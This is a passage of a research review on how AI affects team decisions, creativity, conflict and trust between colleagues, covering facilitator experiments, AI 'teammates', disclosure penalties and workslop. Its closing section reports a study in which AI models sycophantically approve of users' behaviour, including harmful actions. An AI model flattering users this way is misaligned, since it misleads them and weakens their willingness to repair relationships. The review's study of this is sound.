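In the experiment, 414 people in 138 groups of three discussed the candidates by text chat. A third of the groups had no help. In another third, an AI facilitator running on OpenAI's GPT-5 posted messages to the whole group, and in the rest it messaged each member privately. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer beyond what people typed in the chat.

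Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, the facilitator sent that one:

- A summary listed the ratings people had mentioned so far, candidate by candidate. It was meant to help when the group was juggling many details, and nearly everyone received at least one.
- A nudge asked someone who had said little, or had spoken only in general terms, to contribute specifics. It reached 22% of people in the private version and 59% in the shared version, where all three members saw every nudge.
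- A devil's advocate message appeared when the group was agreeing quickly. It named the current favourite and made a case for a rival, and it reached 56% of people in the private version and 76% in the shared one.

Both versions produced the rise in correct decisions described earlier, from 32.6% of groups to 56.5%. Every facilitated group could receive all three kinds of message, so the experiment cannot show how much each kind contributed.

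In the chats, groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private facilitators did not reveal significantly more than those without help, but they repeated public facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much they talked.

Part of the improvement may come from groups agreeing more often, whoever they chose. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and facilitation at least quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate. If 60% of the unaided groups had voted unanimously, for example, about 86% of the facilitated groups would have done so. The share of unanimous votes that were right would then have risen from 54% to 66%, which is still a gain but a smaller one than in the headline figures.

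The facilitator also had information that few workplace systems would have. Its instructions listed which criteria each member had private information about, so it could direct questions about teaching or funding to the right person. No group received a fixed reminder such as "Has everyone said what only they know?", so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit required AI. According to *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, groups in an earlier experiment with an AI facilitator, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, shared more information but did not reliably make better decisions.

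### Drawing out knowledge and supplying it

An AI prompt such as "Ben, what has the supplier told you?" can bring out a fact that no one else in the room has. A prompt such as "Suppliers in this sector are currently running three weeks late" may be just as useful, but it gives everyone the same fact from the same source, and Ben may then not mention a phone call that suggested otherwise.

The facilitator's nudges clearly drew out what members knew. Its summaries and devil's advocate messages were less clear examples, since a summary directs attention to what people have already said, and an argument for a rival option adds some content. But it built both from facts that members had contributed, so a mistake in the AI system's general knowledge was unlikely to spread to all three people.

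Having an AI system supply content can work better when the system has all the facts. Zercher and colleagues gave a hidden-profile task to 81 teams, some of which had a ChatGPT-based teammate. Teams whose AI teammate had all the relevant information made more accurate decisions than teams of people alone. Teams whose AI teammate had only some of the information did not, and they mistrusted the AI and used its information poorly.

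A late-2026 system with access to a company's documents is closer to the teammate that knew everything, and it could solve many hidden profiles by reading the files. It could not read what nobody has written down, such as a client's tone on the phone or an engineer's doubt about a test result. To gather that information, a team needs prompts in the form of questions to its members.

### Whether AI makes ideas more alike

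In brainstorming, views need to differ, even if some are wrong, because a duplicate idea gives the team nothing more to choose from. Doshi and Hauser published the best-known early result in 2024. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) summarises it as showing that ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but the stories as a whole less diverse.

Later work with product ideas had similar results. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combined earlier experiments and measured how similar in meaning the ideas in each pool were. Pools produced with GPT-3 or GPT-4 were less diverse than human ones in all 32 comparisons, though the difference ranged from small to enormous. In the most extreme case, a toy-design task described in the review *AI and jobs* (2025), only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas had no close match in the pool, compared with 100% of the human ideas.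 The review also describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved people's play but led them to choose more similar openings.

These results come from pools of separate contributions. A team may react differently, since its members can build on an AI system's suggestion or reject it. In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), 24 people brainstormed in groups of three, with and without AI, and also alone with AI. People in groups came up with fewer ideas of their own when they had AI, and the quality of the ideas did not change significantly. But groups with AI produced more original and more varied ideas than individuals with AI.

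A much larger experiment suggests that a drop in people's own ideas need not harm the result. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave 148 teams of three students 40 minutes to design products, such as a combined backpack and pet accessory. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best, and 10 minutes on a final check. Some teams had the AI model DeepSeek V3.2 only during the search, some only during selection, some throughout, and some not at all.

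| | No AI | AI during search | AI during selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas written down by the end of the search | 3.9 | 19.8 | 3.8 |
| Share of submitted text that existed before selection began | 22% | 71% | 5% |
| Experts' creativity rating | 4.39 | 4.88 | 4.52 |

When teams used AI during the search, the number of ideas they wrote themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3, but they earned significantly higher ratings than the other two groups in the table. Teams that had AI throughout did just as well. Huang and colleagues attribute this to selection, because the best two or three of 20 ideas should be better than the best two or three of four.

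Teams that first got the AI system during selection largely abandoned the ideas they already had. They used 29% of their requests to seek new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had used the system from the start. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in creativity. Only the person who asked could see the system's answer, and 9.6% of the ideas and passages it gave these teams ended up in the submission without appearing in the team chat, compared with 3.9% for teams that had AI during the search. Content the AI system supplied late was therefore more likely to bypass teammates who might have improved or rejected it.

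The benefit of a large pool depends on how different its ideas are. The researchers did not count exact repeats, but their calculation treats the 20 ideas as independent, and the AI system's ideas may not be. About 19 of the 20 ideas in each pool came from the AI system, and every team used the same model. If a company runs many teams this way, each team might have more ideas to choose from while the company as a whole sees the same few products again and again. The experiment was not designed to test this.

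### What AI added at Procter & Gamble

The best evidence that AI can widen what people contribute comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, which makes household and personal-care products. In a one-day online workshop, they worked on real problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. About half had an assistant built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing how each had been produced.

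| Compared with people working alone without AI | Proposal quality (standard deviations) | Share of proposals in the top 10% | Rise in positive emotions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Adding AI to a pair helped less, and the differences between pairs with and without AI in quality and in top proposals were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger support for using AI in place of a missing colleague than for adding it to a team that already has the right people.

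Without AI, research specialists working alone proposed mostly technical solutions and commercial specialists mostly commercial ones. With AI, that difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals that were either clearly technical or clearly commercial, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues take as a sign that one partner's outlook had dominated. Proposals from pairs with AI were more evenly spread between the two. AI may have helped the less dominant partner's field influence those proposals.

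But the same change can make colleagues more interchangeable. If a chemist and a marketer would each write a balanced proposal with AI, a manager learns less by asking both. Consistent with this, the AI-assisted proposals were more similar in meaning, although their quality varied as much as before. In many proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI. The raters scored how technical each proposal was, so their scores don't show whether it contained what an experienced chemist knows.

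The social results are narrower than the word "teammate" suggests. People reported how enthusiastic, energetic and excited they felt before and after the task, and how anxious, frustrated and distressed. Those with AI felt better on both counts, and pairs with AI had the largest rise in positive feelings. The study did not measure whether partners trusted each other more or would want to work together again. Most had not worked together before, and their collaboration lasted a day. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that less friction may mean less of the disagreement that improves ideas. Four of the eleven authors work for Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the Harvard institute behind the study.

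Everyone in the workshop produced five ideas and then chose one to develop, so the researchers could check whether people had chosen their best. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time and people with AI about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing at random. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because all five of their ideas were better. A stronger model would probably improve the ideas further, but choosing well among them may remain harder for people who did not think of them.

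## When an AI prompt causes conflict or silence in a meeting

Dell'Acqua and colleagues warned that AI might leave teams with too little of the disagreement that improves ideas, while some of Chen's participants feared being called out in front of colleagues. A team that agrees too easily may need an AI system to challenge it, but a team whose members feel attacked may need the system to leave them alone. A single prompt can also cause both problems if it embarrasses someone who then stops raising objections.

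### Disagreement about the work and hostility between colleagues

Organisational researchers distinguish between task conflict and relationship conflict. Task conflict is disagreement about the content or goals of the work, such as whether a product is ready to launch. Relationship conflict is hostility between the people doing the work.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) combined the results of earlier studies and found that teams with more task conflict performed worse. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Researchers had increasingly assumed, they write, that task conflict could make teams more effective. Using many more studies, de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, found practically no relationship (−0.01). More recently, Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, combined 268 samples of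 teams and covered two further kinds of conflict.

| Kind of conflict | What people clash over | Samples | Average correlation with team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The content and goals of the work | 211 | −0.09 |
| Relationship | Each other | 204 | −0.28 |
| Process | How to do the work, and who does what | 40 | −0.33 |
| Status | Who ranks above whom | 15 | −0.38 |

The headline of *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, an announcement from Yuan's school, UIC Business, overstates the case against task conflict. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the spread that Yuan and colleagues estimate, task conflict goes with better performance in nearly 40% of settings. The correlations also don't show that conflict causes poor performance, since a team may start arguing because its project is failing. The link between task conflict and performance was weaker in studies that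 measured performance later than conflict, or that did not let teams rate themselves.

Task conflict did more harm in samples where it was strongly correlated with relationship conflict, probably because people took criticism of their plan as criticism of themselves. It also harmed general effectiveness more than outcomes such as innovation.

Another influence is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. In the standard questionnaire, which Amy Edmondson published in 1999, people rate the accuracy of statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." In a study of 117 project teams by Bradley and colleagues (2012), summarised in Psych Safety's *Reaping the Benefits of Task Conflict in Teams*, psychological safety was one of the conditions under which task conflict helped performance. *We've got creative differences*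 similarly reports that 55 design teams needed both disagreement and a feeling of safety to be creative.

An AI prompt that questions a plan could therefore help one team and hurt another. Much depends on whether people take it as criticism of the plan or of the person who proposed it.

### When an AI system calls a remark off-topic

Suppose six people are meeting to choose a launch date for new payroll software. Lena, who joined three months ago, asks what will happen to staff who change contracts mid-month. An AI system posts in the meeting chat, "This discussion seems unrelated to today's goal, choosing a launch date. Should the group get back on track?"

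The message mentions only the topic, but everyone knows who was speaking, so it works as a public correction of Lena. She now has to defend her question, apologise for it or say nothing while five people wait. Next time she has a question she isn't sure about, she may keep it to herself. Nobody has been hostile, and a survey of the team might find no relationship conflict. The manager might even mistake the silence for agreement and think the meeting went well.

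The prompt may also help in the way some of Chen's participants hoped a neutral mediator would. If Lena was off-topic, no colleague had to interrupt her, and the others can return to the agenda without taking sides.

If the system sends the message only to Lena, she avoids most of the embarrassment. She can quietly drop the question or explain why it matters. She may still feel monitored, particularly if she doesn't know whether her manager can see the message.

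If the manager makes the same remark, more is at stake for her, because he also decides her pay and next project. But he can soften it ("good question, let's take it on Thursday"), and she can ask what he meant. He also has more power than anyone else over whether the group stops to discuss the point. An AI system that only asks the group whether to stop leaves that power with him, unless everyone has an equal vote and feels free to use it.

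Now suppose the prompt is wrong. The new software can't handle contract changes in the middle of a month, and 30 people are due to change contracts on 15 April, so Lena's question should decide the launch date. If the message is public, a colleague who knows about the contracts can say so. Lena can too, but as the newest person in the room she would find it hard to contradict a system that her manager chose. If the message is private, she may say "never mind", and the others will never learn that she dropped the question because of the prompt. A private message is easier on Lena but can be worse for the team. If the manager himself wrongly dismissed the question, the others would know what he had dismissed, though they might hesitate to argue with him.

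An AI system from late 2026 with access to the staff files might have detected the April changes, but people may be slower to question a system that is usually right.

### Feedback from a system that watches people talk

Lena's prompt concerned a single remark, but people may feel more closely monitored by a system that assesses everything they write. Almutairi, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built such a system, tAIfa ("Team AI Feedback Assistant"), for the workplace chat program Slack. It calculated each member's share of the words, how positive the messages sounded and how closely people matched the team's style of writing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, then assessed, for example, whether people ignored each other or used each other's expertise. Each person received individual feedback privately, while feedback on the whole team appeared in the shared channel.

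The experiment had 54 participants in 18 teams of three. Each team spent three ten-minute rounds discussing which items would be most useful in a survival situation, such as being stranded on a desert island. Ten teams received feedback after each round, and the other eight received none.

In the last round, teams with feedback talked for an average of 8.8 minutes, compared with 6.5 for the others, and their members took 7.1 turns each, compared with 5.4. Almutairi and colleagues report both differences as significant, but both results are doubtful. Members of the feedback teams had already taken more turns in the first round, before receiving any feedback (6.3 compared with 4.9). The test of talking time appears to have counted each team three times, once for each member. If each team is counted once, the difference in talking time is no longer significant, based on the published averages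 and spreads.

The questionnaires did not show the better cohesion that the paper's subtitle promises. People with feedback rated their team's cohesion at 4.16 out of 5, and people without it at 4.23. Those with feedback were also slightly less satisfied and slightly less keen to work with the same team again. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the feedback did no detectable harm to relations either. But the participants were mostly strangers who spent an hour together, and a test with 18 teams could easily miss a moderate effect.

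People who received feedback reported working harder, at least when all three rounds are combined. They had three minutes to read two critiques of their behaviour and were then expected to do better, which is one form of pressure to respond.

Participants disagreed about the tone of the feedback. One said it "wasn't always the kindest", and another missed "human touch and empathy". A third liked hearing the truth from something that didn't "tiptoe" around people's feelings. Participants also complained about misunderstood slang and comments taken out of context, and one thought about 20% of the information was wrong. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but it could not satisfy everyone with a single tone. The experiment also doesn't show how people react to individual criticism in public, because all the individual feedback was private.

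### Criticism that a person still has to deliver

People can respond to AI prompts before a meeting without colleagues present, but they may still have to raise the result with those colleagues. Scott and colleagues found that this was often the hard part. Their 18 participants, all employees of one global technology company, each brought details of up to three real meetings, normally including one they expected to be ineffective. In sessions guided by a researcher, they spent about ten minutes on each meeting with an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo. The assistant asked about the meeting's purpose and likely challenges, then wrote a summary that participants could share. They received a follow-up survey after the meetings.

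Several people were happy to share the purpose of a meeting. Sharing its challenges was more delicate, because "poor preparation" or "low attendance" describes somebody's behaviour. One participant feared treating colleagues like schoolchildren. Another, who worried that his collaborators might misunderstand the brief, said, "You don't want them to think that you think that they're a risk." The assistant had helped people write down criticisms that they would then have to deliver themselves, though it had not embarrassed anyone. Some thought they could share the challenges with tact and enough trust, and one reported afterwards that being open about them had improved accountability.

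Rank made it harder for people to act on what they had concluded. Those who were only attending a meeting often couldn't change it. One participant had never suggested cancelling or merging a meeting she considered redundant, because she didn't want "to be the bad guy" or get a lecture from her manager. She and one other participant thought that cancelling or skipping a meeting could offend senior colleagues. For people in this position, a prompt may only clarify a problem they feel unable to mention.

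Some meetings are also mainly for people to get to know each other. One participant said that nobody wants to feel that a relationship is "prescribed", and another worried that busy colleagues would be more likely to skip a meeting with an explicitly social purpose. A third participant would be less likely to use the assistant in one-to-one meetings, where people may want to discuss sensitive matters without any person or software listening.

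Three people made the opposite complaint, that the assistant was too polite and passive, and one of them said it needed to be "pushy" to be useful. Another of the three and two other participants thought that settling their aims in advance could make them less flexible in the meeting. Several liked the idea that everyone would arrive "aligned", but the interviews don't show whether this would mean less confusion about why they were there or that they had dropped their objections beforehand.

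All of this evidence is self-reported, including the accounts of what participants did. One participant, for example, reported that she had sent her summary to the attendees and that they all brought topics to discuss. Scott and colleagues did not observe the meetings or ask the other attendees how they felt. A stronger model connected to company files would spare people from typing out the background, which several participants disliked doing, but it would not make it easier to tell a director that her meeting is pointless.

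### An AI member that disagrees

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how an AI system's manner affects a group. It involved 905 people in 572 groups of three, some all human and others with a language model playing one or two of the members. The experiment hid the AI's involvement, and everyone appeared as "Kevin", "Stuart" or "Bob". The AI members had instructions to be either supportive, encouraging people and seeking consensus, or contrarian, questioning assumptions and disagreeing. Each group spent ten minutes in a text chat about survival items, a moral dilemma involving a self-driving car, or the plot of a film.

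People labelled the AI members as AI only 30.8% of the time, hardly more often than they mistook a human for AI (27.6%). The effects on the groups were nonetheless substantial:

| Compared with all-human groups | One supportive AI member | One contrarian AI member |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety, as people reported it | No significant change | −0.67 standard deviations |
| Quality of the discussion, as raters scored it | +0.59 standard deviations | −0.86 standard deviations |

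The raters did not know which groups contained AI, but they rated whole transcripts, including the AI member's messages. Their scores therefore reflect the AI's behavior as well as the humans'.

The contrarian AI members may have improved people's answers in the survival task. People ranked the items alone before and after the discussion, and Yan and colleagues compared their rankings with those of experts. People who had talked with another human and a contrarian AI member improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. Disagreement may not explain this gain, because people who had talked with two supportive AI members also improved more than the all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations. The survival exercise is a classic, so the AI members' training data may have included good answers. The other two tasks showed no such gains.

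The contrarian members also used more negative and moralising words than the humans did, so the task conflict they caused had some of the tone of relationship conflict. Yan and colleagues found that differences in vocabulary explained little of the drop in safety, but word counts are a crude measure of rudeness. A newer model could probably disagree more tactfully.

For meetings, the bigger limitation is that participants did not know "Stuart" was an AI. AI prompts in Teams or Slack are normally labelled, and people may dismiss an objection more easily when they know it comes from a machine. The experiment shows how a persistently contrary member affects a group of strangers, but it gives only indirect evidence about a system that everyone knows to be AI.

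### An AI system that takes the junior member's side

A labelled AI system that disagreed had a different effect in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. The experiment put 96 people in South Korea into 24 chat groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Roles were assigned at random, and the seniors were to decide whether the junior earned a bonus, though everyone ultimately received the same pay. Groups had 20 minutes to choose a new team leader or a contractor. The instructions gave seniors reasons to prefer the safe option and juniors reasons to prefer the bold one.

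Every group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument, usually phrased as a question, after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinions. The seniors did not know about this channel, which was meant to let juniors disagree without risk because nobody would know there was a dissenter.

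| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (reported, out of 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (reported, out of 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (reported, out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed (measured) | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Counterarguments alone made juniors more satisfied and left their sense of safety roughly unchanged. One junior said that when the AI system also dissented, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". Here the AI system did act as the neutral party some of Chen's participants had hoped for, because it raised an objection that would have been risky for the junior to raise alone.

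The secret channel was meant to protect juniors, but it left them feeling less safe, more marginalised and less influential. The interviews suggest this was partly because seniors felt free to ignore messages that appeared to come from the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. A junior lost nothing when seniors ignored a counterargument the system had generated, but when they ignored a message it had relayed for her, she watched the group dismiss her own opinion and could not say that it was hers. Juniors also had to wait for the system's next turn to see their point appear, and one found the rephrased version too formal.

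Little behavioural evidence supports the paper's claim that the secret channel increases participation. Juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed more characters, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only 12 juniors used the channel. Most groups still did what the seniors wanted, so the higher satisfaction with counterarguments does not mean the juniors gained much power.

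Several differences may explain the contrast with Yan's contrarian members. GPT-4o was labelled, spoke at intervals and acknowledged the other side before disagreeing. It also mostly argued against the seniors, who could withstand it and whose sense of safety stayed high throughout. Its objections supported the junior, whereas Yan's contrarian members challenged whoever was in the group. An AI system that questions the majority may therefore feel reassuring to one person and hostile to another in the same meeting, and a team average would hide this.

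Some participants found GPT-4o's messages inconsistent or beside the point. A late-2026 model would make better arguments, and seniors might take them more seriously. But some seniors dismissed the messages because no person backed them, and better wording would not change that. A team could then have very little disagreement in its discussion even if the AI posts many objections.

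## How AI-assisted words and advice affect trust between colleagues

When a colleague sends AI-written words under their own name, the reader assumes that the colleague means them and has checked them. The reader may trust the colleague less if that proves untrue.

### Ability, goodwill and integrity

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) takes this definition from a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Their model bases trust on three judgements about the other person. Ability is competence at the task. Goodwill (which the model calls benevolence) is caring about someone else's interests as well as one's own. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, such as telling the truth.

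A manager who lets a colleague present her figures to the board relies on his competence, goodwill and honesty. He might misread the figures, take the credit, or claim to have checked them when he hasn't. She can lose one kind of confidence in him and keep the others, for example by deciding that he is kind and honest but bad with spreadsheets.

| What somebody does with AI | Doubt it can raise | Part of trust |
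|---|---|---|
| Sends an apology or feedback that AI wrote | Did the sender mean it? | Goodwill |
| Admits using AI for a piece of work | Could they have done it themselves, and did they try? | Ability and goodwill |
| Hides AI use and gets caught | What else have they hidden? | Integrity |
| Passes on polished but empty AI work | Do they know the subject, and do they care about my time? | Ability and goodwill |
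| Asks AI privately about a dispute | Is my colleague simply in the wrong? | The other person's goodwill |

Schilke and Reimann note that when trust falls, people share less information, monitor each other more and discount each other's guidance. In a team whose members each hold different facts, this could harm the team's work as well as hurt feelings.

### Messages that may not be the sender's own

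Tom misses a deadline, so Marta loses her weekend, and he sends her a thoughtful apology. Before reading it, she thinks he is equally likely to be sorry or to just want the matter closed. Suppose 80% of people who are sorry would write such a message, as would 20% of people who are not. The apology should then raise her estimate that he is sorry from 50% to 80%.

If AI makes a thoughtful apology easy to produce, perhaps 90% of people who are sorry and 80% of those who aren't will send one. Tom's apology then raises her estimate that he is sorry only to 53%. He may be just as sorry, and may have written every word himself, but his apology is weaker evidence because he could easily have sent it without meaning it. Similarly, a written reflection that a teammate shares after a project becomes weaker evidence that its author has thought about what went wrong.

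An experiment on an older technology shows that suspecting someone of using AI and actually receiving AI-suggested messages can have opposite effects. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied Google's "smart replies", short ready-made answers that people can select instead of typing. In the experiment, 219 pairs of crowdworkers discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The software offered suggestions only to randomly chosen participants, and nobody could tell whether a message they received was a suggestion. On average, 14.3% of the messages sent were suggestions.

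The researchers compared partners who were randomly offered suggestions with partners who were not. Comparing frequent users with infrequent ones would have been misleading, because people who accept suggestions may be more agreeable to begin with. Since the offer was random, the suggestions probably caused any difference in how people rated the two groups. Dividing that difference by how much more the first group used suggestions gives an estimate of the effect of use. By this method, people rated their partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them when the partners used more suggestions. The estimates are rough, and for cooperation the largest plausible effect is about ten times the smallest.

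After the chat, participants guessed how often their partner had used AI suggestions. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). Those who suspected more use rated their partner as less cooperative and more dominant, and felt less close to them, even after adjustment for actual use. This does not show that suspicion caused the worse ratings, because participants may have suspected AI use when a partner seemed stiff and unfriendly.

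It is also unclear why actual use improved ratings. A warmer tone may not be the reason. In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, negative suggestions made conversations more negative, but Google's usual suggestions did not make them significantly more positive than having no suggestions.

The participants were strangers who would not deal with each other again, and the AI's suggestions were short. A late-2026 assistant could write Tom's whole apology, including a specific mention of the weekend. Marta would have more to gain from a well-phrased message than the participants did, but she would also have more reason to wonder whether Tom wrote it.

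More recent work confirms that people are especially sensitive to AI use in personal messages. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people saw those who used AI for such messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when users finished the message themselves, gave good reasons and were honest about using AI. Using AI to write code or organise schedules drew far less criticism. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the sender's apparent lack of effort. It also notes that people react more harshly to descriptions of AI use than in live conversations.

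There are good reasons to worry less about authorship. Marta has other evidence about Tom, such as whether he meets the next deadline, and an AI system may help someone writing in a second language say what they mean. The same review describes an experiment in which people partly blamed the AI when a conversation failed. Hohenstein and colleagues point out that they would otherwise have put that part of the blame on their conversation partner.

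That reply is weaker if colleagues have little contact except through AI. Fortune (2026) reports that an employee felt unable to work out how to deal with a boss because it was "just his AI and my AI going back and forth". Leena Rinne of Skillsoft calls this "socially offloading". This is one anecdote from a company that sells leadership training, but it describes a real gap. The employee has little to judge the boss by, and has not caught him being unkind or incompetent.

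### Admitting AI use, or hiding it

Tom could tell Marta that AI helped him. Openness usually seems like the way to keep people's trust, and *Generative AI and Teamwork* (Jafarpisheh, 2025), a master's thesis reviewing 31 studies, recommends disclosure for that reason.

In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than those who said nothing, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an account from the researchers' university. It reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less. Trust was still lower when people said that AI had only proofread the text or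 that a human had reviewed the result.

The two researchers argue that people lose trust because AI use departs from how they expect others to work. In their example, a human resources manager admits using ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her team may think first that hiring doesn't normally work this way, then that she is not committed to the job, and finally that the shortlist does not reflect her own judgement. In their later experiment, disclosing AI use lowered people's ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity in that order, and trust fell as a result.

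Using AI could raise or lower a person's perceived ability, because colleagues may think that she can do more with it, or that she can no longer do the work without it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, in which those who used AI at work expected others to think less of their competence and motivation, and others did. According to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where the three researchers work, people judged AI users more harshly than those who asked a colleague for help, a difference that an objection to getting help in general would not explain.

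The safest course for Tom might seem to be silence. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party exposes AI use than when the user admits it. Suppose admitting it costs an amount of trust *d*, exposure costs a larger amount *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Someone who cares only about reputation will keep quiet if

*pe* < *d*, or *p* < *d*/*e*

If being found out for using AI damages trust twice as much as admitting it, hiding it does less damage on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. The chance is probably below that for one email to a stranger, but colleagues exchange many documents. If each document has a 2% chance of revealing that its author used AI, the chance of at least one exposure in 50 documents is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The comparison is not quite fair, since someone who is open about using AI may also lose trust more than once.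 But exposure damages trust in the author's integrity in particular, and a colleague may start to doubt documents they had already accepted.

### Whether the penalty fades

Nearly everyone in an office may soon use AI, and it is hard for people to look down on a colleague for something they do themselves. The penalty could then disappear even if nobody changes how they disclose their AI use.

*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an early version of their research, describes a hiring task in which participants' choices had real consequences for them. Participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. If this is mainly a prejudice among non-users, it should shrink as more people use AI. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, the loss of trust was also smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. But it did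 not vanish, and Reimann told Ober that it persisted even among frequent AI users.

Atlassian, which sells software for teams, reports that the tendency to see AI users as lazy almost disappears in companies that celebrate AI use. People there even rate AI users as more efficient than colleagues who do not mention AI. Across the whole study, employees who said they had used AI to help the team were rated 11 percentage points higher for effort than those who wanted to save themselves time, but both groups still rated well below employees who did not mention AI. Atlassian has a commercial interest in concluding that companies should celebrate AI. The study also compares different companies rather than the same companies over time, so firms that celebrate AI may simply attract people who already approve of it.

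The penalty might also change form. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that once AI is standard, observers learn little from knowing who uses it and react to the results instead. It found that people's reactions to a colleague's AI-assisted performance varied with how interdependent their tasks were. Marta might then stop caring whether Tom used AI and start resenting or admiring how much he gets done with it.

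### Polished work that somebody else has to repair

A colleague can pass on AI output that looks finished but lacks substance, leaving the recipient to work out what it means, check it and redo it. The popular name for such output is "workslop".

The term "workslop" became widely known in September 2025 through a Harvard Business Review article by researchers from BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They had surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, and 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated that each instance took almost two hours to deal with. Of the recipients, 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy afterward, and about half saw the sender as less capable.

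The argument behind the term does not depend on those figures. Writing a ten-page report used to take hours, which limited how many pointless ones a person could produce. If AI cuts Tom's time from four hours to ten minutes but adds two hours to Marta's, the team still saves almost two hours in total, but Tom gets all the benefit and Marta has more work. If five recipients each lose two hours, the team loses more than six hours overall.

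A survey can show that many people recognise and resent workslop, but not how often it occurs or how much trust it destroys, because recipients decided for themselves what counted. They would remember an infuriating report better than a useful one, and might never notice that AI had helped with the useful one. Hohenstein's participants mostly guessed wrong about AI use, which gives some reason to doubt that recipients can tell when a colleague has used it. Recipients also estimated lost time from memory, which is less reliable than recording it as they worked.

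The survey also doesn't separate distrust of AI use from distrust of poor work. People trust AI users less even when the quality of the work is the same, and they would presumably trust Tom less if he had written an empty report by hand. An independent test could separate the two causes by giving each manager a thorough or an empty report, with or without a note that AI wrote it. If an empty report reduces trust by the same amount with or without the note, workslop is ordinary bad work in larger quantities. If the note reduces trust much more for an empty report than for a thorough one, people are reacting to something specific, perhaps the sense that the sender spent ten minutes on a report that took up two hours of their time.

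A late-2026 model would produce fewer obviously empty reports, but they would still leave out whatever Tom failed to tell it, such as the client's real objection to the last proposal. The omission would be harder to spot in a better-written report, so Marta might spend longer finding it or miss it.

### Private advice about a colleague

AI can also affect trust when colleagues never see its words. Suppose Tom argues with Marta, then describes the argument to a chatbot and asks whether he was wrong. The chatbot has only his side of the story and may tend to agree with him. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery from an AI system "sycophancy".

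In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how common sycophancy is in AI models and how it affects people. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 descriptions of personal situations. The models approved of what people had done 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They also approved of 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

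The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which most people thought they were wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with an AI model set up to either approve or disapprove of what they had done.

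| Situation | People | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Drop in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
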